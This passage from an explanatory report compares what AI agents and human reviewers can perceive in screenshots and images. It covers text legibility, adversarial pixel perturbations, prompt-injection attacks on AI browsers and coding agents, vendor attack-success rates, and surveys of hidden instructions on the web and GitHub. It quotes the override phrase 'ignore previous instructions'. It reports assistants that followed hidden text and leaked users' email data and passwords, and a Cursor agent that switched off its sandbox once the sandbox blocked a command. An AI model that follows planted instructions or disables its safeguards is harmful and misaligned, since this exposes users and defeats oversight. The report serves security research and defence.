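| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high (same as default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
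| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ultra high | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, default | 4–6 | 4.2 | 4–6 | rejected |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4–6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smallest canvas, every model could read codes of 6 pixels or less. On the largest, Sonnet needed 12.0 pixels and Flash, at its default setting, needed 13.2.

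Resizing explains most of the increase for Claude. On the two largest canvases, the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one, so if resizing were the only factor, the smallest readable text should be 1.74 times as large under the older limit. The ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the 8000-pixel canvas, but only about 1.55 for both on the 4096-pixel canvas.

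Qwen's results are harder to explain. Its host leaves the three smaller canvases at full size, yet the smallest text Qwen could read rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the canvas grew across those three sizes. The larger image itself apparently made small text harder for Qwen to read.

The 4.2-pixel results are close to the smallest size in the exam, so the best models may be able to read smaller letters. On canvases the service shrank, Sonnet's readable size works out at roughly 3.1 to 3.5 pixels in the image it received. A capital E has three bars and two gaps, so drawing one sharply takes five rows of pixels. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring rows into greys, which evidently keep enough of the letter's shape for a model to use.

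At 64 pixels per degree, 4.2 pixels is about 3.9 arcminutes, slightly smaller than a letter on the 20/20 line of an eye chart, and 12 pixels is about 11 arcminutes. So the best models roughly match a person with good eyesight on a small image, but on a very large one, a person viewing the original file can read smaller text than the models can.

### What models do when the detail is gone

The models rarely claimed to read a code that was too small. Vohra and Xu found that no model correctly read any code less than half the readable size. Sonnet and Sol's answers for these codes counted as confident 98% of the time, but in each of those answers the model stated that the code was unreadable.

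The result was less reassuring for questions about photographs. The team took 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos and added the option "The image does not show enough detail to tell." It then looked at the questions a model got wrong when given the whole photo but right when given the same photo in pieces, because in these cases the detail was most likely lost in the whole photo.

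Claude and Gemini chose the new option about half the time. Gemini gave all its other wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70 or more out of 100, so confident wrong answers made up 48% of these cases for Gemini Flash-Lite and 43% for Gemini Flash, compared with 9% for Claude Haiku and 5% for Claude Sonnet.

Vohra and Xu think the format explains much of the contrast with the codes, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. An agent's task is probably closer to multiple choice than to an eye exam, since it usually has to choose one of several buttons. A confident explanation from the agent is therefore weak evidence that it could read the text beside the button.

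Sending each photo as an overview plus up to nine tiles recovered much of the lost detail, raising accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, but mainly because OpenAI's default had rejected 215 of the photos when they were sent whole. Sol had already scored 79.0% on the whole photos that were accepted.

Another method used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles did. The model first names the region it needs, then receives a crop of it from the original along with the overview. Flash scored 83.0% with this method and 80.5% with tiles, while Sonnet scored 81.0% with this method and 83.5% with tiles.

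Avoiding the shrinking accounts for only part of the gain from tiles. Tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet on the 304 of 601 photos that Claude received at full size. The team attributes this to a small object filling more of each tile than of the whole photo.

The readable sizes are also a poor guide to anything other than text. Vohra and Xu tried using them to predict which photos needed tiles, by checking whether a detail 16 pixels tall would survive the resizing. For Claude and Gemini, the check predicted that at least 96% of the photos didn't need tiles, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiles for every photo. Even if an agent can read 6-pixel letters, a reviewer can't assume that it can make out a 16-pixel icon.

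With Claude, it worked better to send the whole photo first and add tiles only if the answer was uncertain. This method came within 1.4 points of always using tiles.

### A thumbnail and a full-size file

Suppose an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 receives a 2560×1440 screenshot with a line of text in 12-pixel capitals. The image fits the current limit, so the letters stay 12 pixels tall, well over twice the size Sonnet needed on the 2048-pixel canvas. The reviewer's dashboard shows the screenshot 640 pixels wide, which shrinks the letters to 3 pixels. At 64 pixels per degree, that is 2.8 arcminutes, well below the 20/20 threshold, so the reviewer can't read a line that the agent can.

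Moving closer to the monitor makes the blurred text larger but adds no detail. The people tested by İncidelen and colleagues could sit as close as they liked, but they still couldn't make out the outlined phrases in the smaller images. The reviewer has to open the full-size file, where the letters are 12 pixels tall and easy to read.

With a larger screen and an older model, the full-size file can instead mislead the reviewer about what the model could read. Suppose a 3840×2160 screenshot includes a line of fine print, in capitals 6 pixels tall, stating that the train ticket is non-refundable. The application shrinks the image to 1456×819 before sending it, which reduces the letters to 2.3 pixels tall, too small for any model in the exam to read reliably.

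The application saves the original, however, so a reviewer investigating a complaint can zoom in to 300% and read the condition without difficulty. The model never received a legible copy, but the reviewer is likely to conclude that the agent ignored a clearly visible warning. A current Claude model would have received the letters at 4 pixels, about the limit of what it can read. Unless the log includes the model input image, the reviewer has to know the model and the resizing rule to tell whether the agent ignored the warning or could not read it.

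A reviewer can test whether the agent could read a line by resizing the whole screenshot as the application did and sending it to the same model. This is fairer than cropping the line out of the saved file, which overstates what the agent could read at the time because a crop gives the letters more of the model's input than they had in the full screenshot.

### Whether clean codes overstate ordinary reading

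Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, studied text that was much less clean than printed codes on a grey background. They recruited people online to walk backwards while filming packaging, books and other objects with text on them, so that the same words became steadily smaller and more degraded. The median text height fell from 28.0 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last. The test set had 1,331 frames from 224 videos.

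Models began to lose accuracy on these frames when the text was about 20 pixels tall. On computer-generated eye charts, most of the same models still read at least 90% of characters correctly at about 5 pixels, which agrees well with Vohra and Xu's results. Tests on clean text therefore suggest that models can read degraded text about four times smaller than they actually can.

That factor is approximate because Tang and Shin estimated the text height in later frames from how much the filmed object had shrunk. They gave each model one attempt with no zooming, and they left out Claude models, which declined to transcribe long passages from copyrighted books.

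Most text in a screenshot is much more like the eye chart than the video frame, because the browser draws each letter sharply and nothing moves. The 20-pixel figure applies more to photographs, scanned receipts and videos on a page. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can also make text hard to read.

Models also failed in different ways on the video frames. Tang and Shin told them to return nothing if no text was legible. On frames with text of 20 pixels or less, GPT-5 returned nothing 14.5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 7.4%. When GPT-5 did answer, about 6% of its words were not in the correct text, compared with 21% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

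A model may also transcribe text without making good use of it. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, gave models short passages as images and asked questions about them. The letters were about 6 pixels tall, and Shi enlarged the same images to make the letters 9, 15 and 24 pixels tall, which added no new information.

On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from ordinary text, its transcripts contained the answer 49% of the time at 9 pixels and 86% at 15. When it answered directly from the image, it was right only 64% of the time at 15 pixels and needed 24 pixels to reach 81%. It scored 79% when given its own 15-pixel transcript instead of the image.

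Models that write out their reasoning before answering did little or no worse from an image than from their own transcript of it, because the reasoning usually quotes the relevant text. On questions where the transcript contained the answer, GPT-6.1 did 3.6 points worse from the image, and Gemini 4 did no worse. The gap is therefore likely to be larger for an agent that clicks without first writing out its reasoning. Such an agent might read a line of text correctly in a test and still fail to take it into account when it acts.

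### People and models reading the same sentences

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from research on typefaces. In *Assessment of newly designed fonts for visual accessibility* (Legge, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), 21 young adults read short sentences aloud from a bright screen, with black text on white at 13 sizes.

The participants had better than standard eyesight, and on average they could name single letters 3.6 arcminutes tall. In sentences, where context helps, they could read text with an x-height of 2.7 to 2.9 arcminutes, depending on the font. They reached full speed at 4.4 to 5.6 arcminutes, less than half the 12 that Legge and Bigelow gave. Part of the reason may be that they were reading aloud, at a top speed of about 142 words a minute, which is less demanding on the eyes than fast silent reading.

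The team gave images of the same sentences to ten vision-language models and to Seeing AI, an app for people with impaired vision. It also blurred the sentences to imitate poor eyesight and measured how much larger the text then had to be. Nine of the eleven systems needed about the same increase as people did. The exceptions were two Claude models, which had needed larger letters than the others before any blurring.

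These results don't establish whether people or models can read smaller text on a screen. The team measured text size in arcminutes for people and in pixels for models, and compared the two only on how much blurring changed their results. It also moved people back to 160 centimetres for the smallest sizes so that the letters still had enough pixels. A reviewer looking at a thumbnail sees letters that are both small and coarse. The models are also old, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

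None of these studies tested people and current models on the same small interface text under real review conditions, where a reviewer has a few seconds, a thumbnail or compressed video, and nothing marking the line that matters. A realistic experiment would reproduce those conditions and record how often reviewers open the full-size file. That may matter more than eyesight, since almost everyone who opens the file can read a 12-pixel letter.

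## Experiments with pixel changes too small for people to see

A reviewer can enhance or enlarge a screenshot to read faint or tiny text, then decide whether it explains the agent's action. An image can also change a model's output without containing any words. An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image's pixel values that makes a model answer as if the image showed something else. To a person, the image looks the same or nearly the same.

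### How many tiny changes add up

Researchers usually limit a perturbation by capping the change to any one pixel value at a bound written ε (epsilon). With ε = 2/255, every red, green and blue value in the image may change, but by no more than 2 levels out of 255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If an input changes by at most ε, its contribution to the score changes by at most ε times the size of its weight. In the worst case, every contribution moves the same way:

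largest shift = ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

A picture of about 577×577 pixels has about a million colour values. If a linear score gives those values weights with a mean absolute size of 0.001, the absolute weights add up to 1,000. Changing every value by 2/255, up or down according to the sign of its weight, then raises the score by 2/255 × 1,000, or about 7.8, though each value contributes only a tiny fraction of that. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, a shift of 7.8 can raise the probability from 2% to 98%.

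Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size and each value randomly moves up or down by 2/255, the typical shift is about 0.008, a thousandth of the worst case.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already found barely visible changes that made image classifiers fail on every picture they tried. One network labelled a series of altered photos "ostrich". On handwritten digits, the classifiers got every altered image wrong. They still classified about half the digits correctly after the team added random noise more than 15 times as strong, which left the digits hardly readable to people. Changes computed for one network also caused errors in others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

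Szegedy and colleagues thought these images occupied rare pockets that a highly nonlinear network leaves between ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the images arise because networks behave too much like linear models. Later work supports only part of the linear explanation. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that, in networks with random weights, a single step based on the linear approximation is enough to flip the output. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption on real images and found that an image and its perturbed copy lie in different linear regions of the network. The network was also more nonlinear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction.

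More recent explanations concern what networks learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that models rely on patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images but are easily disrupted by small changes. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. The linear sum still helps explain why such small changes can alter a model's output.

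### Why enhancing the image doesn't help

Enhancing an image can make faint text readable, but a perturbation contains no text to recover. A reviewer who looks longer will still see only the watch or hotel room in the picture.

Even a reviewer who could subtract the original picture from the altered one would learn only which pixels had changed. The magnified difference usually looks like noise, although *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging the perturbations from many networks can bring out recognisable shapes, such as a frog. A reviewer has only one altered image, so cannot do this averaging.

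People also cannot reliably guess how a model labelled an image. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate a machine's label, even for pictures that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly between images. It fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and for answer options that people could match by colour or other superficial features.

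### Whether people see or respond to perturbations

Perturbations become easier to see as ε increases. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to pick out altered photos of birds. Each person judged ten photos in five versions, the original and copies altered with ε at 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. People did poorly at 1 and 2, but identified most altered photos at 4 and over 80% of them at 8.

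These people had seen examples and knew that some photos were altered, so a reviewer with no warning would presumably notice fewer of the changes. But small changes are probably easier to see on the plain background of a web page than among feathers and foliage.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people to see whether a perturbation can push them towards the same mistake as a model. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to cut short further processing. The participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were large (ε = 32/255), and people could notice them on the screen.

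Any strong change to a picture might cause errors just by spoiling it, so the team used the same perturbation upside down as a control, which had almost no effect on the test models. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the perturbed images than on the upside-down controls. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane. They chose the label that the perturbation favoured more often than chance.

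People generally recognised the perturbed images correctly when they had unlimited time. The experiment shows that people and networks share some weaknesses, but under conditions quite unlike those of a screenshot review.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, with ε from 2 to 16 out of 255. Participants saw two almost identical copies of a picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In the strictest version, with 389 participants, the picture showed neither of the two things participants were asked about. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the question alternated between the two. This ruled out the possibility that people were just picking the sharper or less distorted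 copy.

Across three versions of the experiment, people's choices followed the perturbation about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance, on average. In the strictest version at ε = 2, they followed it on 52% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network not used to compute the perturbations followed them on 85.3% of trials.

Such changes do affect people, but the effect is so small that researchers needed hundreds of participants and a forced choice between near-identical pictures to measure it. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name what a single altered image showed, participants made few errors even at ε = 16. A reviewer's job is much closer to this naming task, so a reviewer would most likely see the original content and miss whatever had influenced the agent.

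The experiments may still understate how much small pixel changes can affect people. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out that the usual methods for finding a network's weak points don't work on people, so researchers have to use perturbations computed for machines. Perturbations computed on models closer to human vision may have larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to resist perturbations to find fairly small changes that strongly altered what people reported seeing. However, it limited the total change to an image, so individual pixels could change by more than a limit on each pixel value would allow.

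### What happens to the pixels on the way to the model

In most of these experiments, the altered image went directly to the model. An image on a web page goes through more steps before it reaches the model, and several of them change pixel values about as much as a perturbation does.

A screenshot rounds pixel values to whole levels, so it can't store changes smaller than one level. In the best-known example of a perturbation, a change of less than one level made a network label a panda as a gibbon. Elsayed and colleagues note that an ordinary PNG file could not store that change.

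The computer may then convert the colours to suit the monitor. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *EnvInjection*, point out that the same page can produce different screenshot pixels on two types of monitor. In their tests, the conversion alone made ordinary perturbations fail, but some perturbations still affected web agents after the whole process.

Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so an increase of two levels in one pixel may cancel a decrease of two levels in the next. Even slight resizing has this effect. Qwen2.5-VL rounds an image's width and height to multiples of 28, which resizes a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1932×1092 and recalculates its pixels.

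*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) gives some idea of how much damage resizing and compression do. It tested harmless images, computed to raise the accuracy of three small models on ordinary tasks. Resizing the images lowered the models' accuracy by 21 to 39 percentage points. Saving them as high-quality JPEGs lowered one model's accuracy by 34 points but the other two models' by only 4 to 5. Nearly all the loss from JPEG came from averaging colour over blocks of 2×2 pixels.

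Mild compression seems to do little harm in normal use. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found a level of JPEG compression that didn't change the answers of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Heavy compression changed 16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on average.

The same steps can also mislead an investigation. If the log keeps a JPEG copy of a screenshot that the model received as a PNG, the saved file may no longer contain the perturbation. When a reviewer sends that file back to the model, it may give a sensible answer, and the reviewer may wrongly conclude that the image did not affect the agent's action.

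### From small open models to current closed ones

Computing a perturbation usually requires access to a model's internal workings, so much of the research uses small open models. Whether the results apply to the closed models behind commercial agents depends on whether the perturbations transfer, that is, whether a perturbation computed for one model also affects another.

How well an attack transfers from one model to another seems to depend mainly on the vision encoder. In tests with the open model LLaVA, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found strong transfer within a family of encoders and limited transfer between families, even when the language model was the same. Size alone may offer little protection. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier tests in which neither higher resolution nor a larger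 language model made open models more robust. A model's contrast sensitivity curve may be more informative than its size, since Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that the curve helps predict performance on perturbed images.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecisionRobust* that image changes transferred weakly and unevenly between models that choose from a set of options instead of writing text. They altered images for 160 questions, 30 of which used screenshots, with ε = 8/255. The three models used to compute the changes then failed on 72% to 83% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. For four other models, the figures were 7%, 11%, 20% and 40%. Those four figures fell to between 6% and 32% when the researchers left out images on which two independent checking models also answered incorrectly.

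The evidence on large closed models is more worrying. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed the pixel changes using only publicly available models, then tested them on commercial systems. They altered eight photos of well-documented historical events and asked each model five times per photo whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%.

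Preventing a model from recognising something was easier than making the model mistake it for a particular alternative. Given 90 altered photos of public figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to identify the real person 84% of the time but named the intended substitute only 22% of the time.

These tests generally allowed each color value in a pixel to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. At that limit, most of Redgrave and Czajka's forewarned participants could spot an altered photo. The results therefore don't show that changes of 1 or 2 levels, which people usually miss, would work as well on closed models. Developers have also released successors to the tested models since then.

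Zhang and colleagues found that images with prominent text were harder to alter effectively, presumably because the models read the text so well. For a picture of a medicine box, they used changes of up to 32/255, a size that Elsayed and colleagues had chosen so that people would notice the changes. Most screenshots are full of text, which may give agents some protection, but not completely. In one test with a screenshot of a news article, five of six models named the wrong person even though the headline gave the right name.

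Perturbations that make a model misrecognize an image transfer between models much more consistently than those that make it follow planted instructions. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a partial explanation, which is that images computed to make a model break its safety rules can transfer between models whose internal representations are closely aligned. A perturbation is therefore more likely to make an agent running on a closed model misjudge a product photo than follow a hidden command. A person reviewing that misjudgment would see an ordinary photo and a slightly odd choice by the agent.

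A reviewer who suspects a perturbation can slightly shrink the image given to the model, resubmit it to the same model, and see whether the answer changes. A changed answer is only weak evidence, because ordinary distortions also cause errors. When Lan and colleagues tried noise, blur, brightness changes, compression and reduced resolution at several strengths, at least one version caused an error on 87% or more of the screenshot questions that a model had first answered correctly. Comparing the screenshot with a clean re-render of the page is a more direct check.

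## Reports from deployed browsers and web pages

Several companies now sell browsers with a built-in AI assistant that can act on web pages using the accounts its user is logged in to. Security researchers have shown that some of these assistants follow instructions in text their users had probably not noticed, and other researchers have counted how often such text appears on public pages. This evidence comes from real products and pages, but the researchers rarely tested what people saw.

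### Brave's reports on Comet and Fellou

In October 2025, the browser company Brave described faults in two rival products, Perplexity's Comet and Fellou. Comet let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that Comet's assistant would follow instructions written in faint light blue on a yellow background.

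In a blog post also titled *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison describes the picture in the demonstration as a yellow wall with wooden shutters. When the user asked who the author was, the assistant read the faint text and followed its instructions, looking up the user's email address and sending it to an outside website.

Comet's code is not public, so Chaikin and Sahib could not tell how the text reached the model. They suspected that the browser ran text recognition on the image first. If so, the model's sensitivity to contrast did not matter, and the best record of its input would have been the recognized text, which the user never saw. Either way, the letters were in the screenshot, and stretching its contrast would probably have revealed them.

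Fellou had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, but it was vulnerable to visible ones. When a user asked the browser to go to a page, it sent the page's visible content to its model, which treated instructions there as if the user had given them. In Brave's test, instructions on a page led the assistant to open the user's Gmail and send the title of a recent email to an outside site. The user could have read those instructions, though perhaps not before the assistant acted on them.

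Only the Comet fault is evidence of a perception gap, and it is weaker evidence than the title of Brave's post suggests. Chaikin and Sahib call the text both "nearly-invisible" and "imperceptible", but they give no colour values and report no test with viewers. Even a very low contrast ratio would not prove that people couldn't see the letters, because light blue and yellow also differ in hue, which the ratio doesn't measure.

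They also give no success rate, so their demonstration shows that one version of Comet could fail in this way, but not how often it did. Brave also had a commercial interest because it was developing a competing agent, Leo, as Chaikin and Sahib had mentioned in *Agentic Browser Security* two months earlier. That is a good reason to want independent tests, particularly of whether people can see the text.

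### Which faults the vendors fixed

Brave had already reported to Perplexity that summer that hidden text in a Reddit post had led Comet's assistant to fetch a one-time password from the user's Gmail and disclose it. Swipe Insight's timeline shows a first fix after two days, which Brave found incomplete, and an apparent fix in August that also proved incomplete. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the fault and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*.

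Chaikin and Sahib mention no reply or fix from either company for the October faults, and Willison could not tell from their post whether either had acted. At Opera's request, Brave withheld another fault, in Opera's Neon browser, and published it later.

Cursor, an AI coding tool, has a built-in browser that its agent can read. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security made a page that showed the developer a harmless-looking "Start setup" button while the agent read a command hidden behind it. The agent asked to run the command, which the developer could approve with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what programs can do, blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though the page contained no instruction to do so.

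The test command only opened a calculator, and the attack did not work every time. The developer could refuse, but the button made a request to run a command look like a normal part of setup.

| Fault | Reported to the vendor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, concealed text on a page | 25 July 2025 | Perplexity declared it fixed; Brave found the fix incomplete after 20 August 2025 |
| Comet, faint text in a screenshot | 1 October 2025 | No fix mentioned in Brave's disclosure of 21 October 2025 |
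| Fellou, visible text on a page | 20 August 2025 | No fix mentioned in the same disclosure |
| Cursor, command hidden behind a button | 10 September 2026 | Fixed on 1 October 2026 |

### Anthropic's tests of its Chrome agent

Developers can test their own products repeatedly, so they can publish attack success rates. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, gives results for 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The agent worked without asking for confirmation, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

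These figures cover both text that people could see and text they could not. The one successful attack that Anthropic describes in detail was a fully visible email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons.

A smaller test is more relevant to the perception gap. It covered four types of browser-specific attack, including form fields that were in the DOM but not on the screen, and text in the URL or tab title. The new safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or the results for each type, so it is hard to know how reliable the 0% figure is.

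Users can see at least part of the address and tab title at the top of the browser window, although Anthropic describes both as places where only an agent might see the text. A reviewer may not see either, because a screenshot of the viewport leaves out the browser's controls.

Anthropic has since published several more rates:

| Published | Model | Attacks | Without added safeguards | With them |
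|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per test environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how much the success rate depends on the attacks used. With the safeguards available in November 2025, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time in that month's test and 16.7% in the later one. Anthropic had also changed how it ran and graded the tests, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference. When it published the first figure, Anthropic warned that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection.

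By August 2026, no attack in the original test succeeded against the newest models, so Anthropic retired the test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports an attack success rate in the harder test of 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 with all safeguards on and 0% for three other models. These percentages count only the attacks that reached the model. The Decoder contrasts Anthropic's recent results with OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

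One of the 2026 safeguards checks each action against the user's original request, so it can block a harmful action even if nobody knows what text prompted it. But like human approval, it can miss actions that are bad only because of what prompted them.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes results from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall. The rate was 4.1% when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it was coding, and 0.0% when it used other software tools. These tests used none of Anthropic's safeguards specific to prompt injection. The graphical interface tests are the closest to an agent working from screenshots, but their results do not separate text that people could see from text they could not.

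### Hidden prompts in preprints, résumés and a court filing

In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions in preprints, research papers posted online before peer review. The papers came from researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Search Engine Journal. The hidden text was coloured to match the page and instructed any AI model reviewing the paper to give it a positive review.

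A human reviewer who opened such a paper saw blank space where the instruction was. Software that extracts text from a PDF usually ignores its colour, so a chatbot given the file could receive the instruction along with the rest of the paper. A model given only images of the pages could not. The case is therefore good evidence that people and models can receive different versions of one document, but not that models see better than people. A reviewer can find the hidden text by selecting everything on the page or copying it into a plain text editor.

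The number of institutions does not show how common hidden instructions are in papers, because it does not include how many papers Nikkei checked. A May 2026 study found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés, or about 2,000. Applicants have an obvious motive to add them, and many know that software will screen their résumés.

In 2026, Microsoft found 31 companies whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contained hidden instructions meant to add the companies to an AI assistant's memory. That summer, a US court filing was found to contain hidden instructions, and the court sanctioned the plaintiff.

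### What researchers count as hidden on the web

Hidden instructions are much rarer on ordinary web pages than in résumés. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. After discarding false matches, such as tutorials about prompt injection, they were left with 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about ten instructions per million addresses. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387.

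The team classed about 87% of these instructions as not visible to people. About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser never displays, such as code comments and metadata. The other 4,608 were in parts of the page that a browser can display. The team loaded those pages in Chrome in January 2026 and classed 2,703 of the instructions as hidden and 236 as visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load.

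An instruction in this second group counted as hidden if, for example, the page's styling kept it from displaying, something else covered it, it was no larger than a pixel, or it was outside the visible part of the window. It also counted if its contrast ratio was below 4.5:1, W3C's minimum for comfortable reading. The definition therefore includes grey text that most people can read easily, and it may include text that a visitor could have reached by scrolling.

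Low contrast was the most common sign, with 2,397 cases, and 1,802 instructions lay outside the visible area. Many instructions met more than one condition. The number that a visitor could not have read is therefore probably below 2,703, but the published counts do not show by how much.

Most of the instructions would not reach the agents that people supervise through screenshots. More than half, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page, which appears in neither a screenshot nor the DOM. However, the total excludes any instructions written inside images, like the one in the Comet case, because a text search cannot find them.

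Only 13 of the instructions were meant to obtain private information. Another 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system, often by telling it to return random numbers, and 4,093 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted material. The Internet Archive had copies of some of the affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained such instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues also gave 100 of the pages to 13 models and asked for summaries. Models followed the embedded instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its HTML. The HTML often contains signs that a passage is hidden, and converting the page to plain text removes them. Some models also failed to summarize the page because the HTML was too long, which lowered the HTML figure.

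Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, ran a small test of this conversion on a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained five instructions that visitors could not see and one that they could. Three of the hidden instructions reached the model as ordinary text, as did the visible one. Visitors saw that the service cost £52 a year, but the text the model received followed that price with a request to tell the user that the service was free.

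Google also scanned Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that malicious instructions had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the instructions looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands. Some attempts are more serious. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

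### Hidden text on GitHub

Hidden text can be defined more strictly on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, and counted text that the site does not display but that an agent receives in the raw version of a post.

About 4.9 million of these, or 3.4%, contained hidden text, most of it notes to human editors, commented-out passages and markers left by software. Only 2,281 contained hidden text addressed to AI, and 43 of those were attacks. A detector that flagged any hidden text would therefore raise about 114,000 alerts for each attack.

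An AI classifier that judged the text's purpose was also unreliable. Of the posts that reached the final manual review, it had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of these. They also found 11 attacks that the classifier had put in a different category.

One confirmed attack was in a bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. To a maintainer, it looked like an ordinary report about special characters in a password-like key, but hidden text told the project's AI agent to expose one of its access credentials. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline, one small model followed 19% of them, and none worked after they removed the hidden comments.

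Two-thirds of the hidden text addressed to AI was projects' messages to their own agents, such as a note that one agent had claimed a task. In ten projects, 47 of these messages recorded that someone had approved a change or bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment on a project can imitate such a message, so an agent could act on a forged approval that no one reading the page would see.

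## Studies of people supervising agents as they work

Supervisors can also miss legible text in plain view, which matters because some companies rely on people to watch their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Operator, OpenAI's 2025 browser agent. A person must confirm actions with real-world consequences before Operator takes them, and must actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, in what OpenAI calls "watch mode".

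Much of the research on this kind of supervision uses dark patterns, page designs that push people into choices they did not intend to make. A common example is a paid extra that is already ticked.

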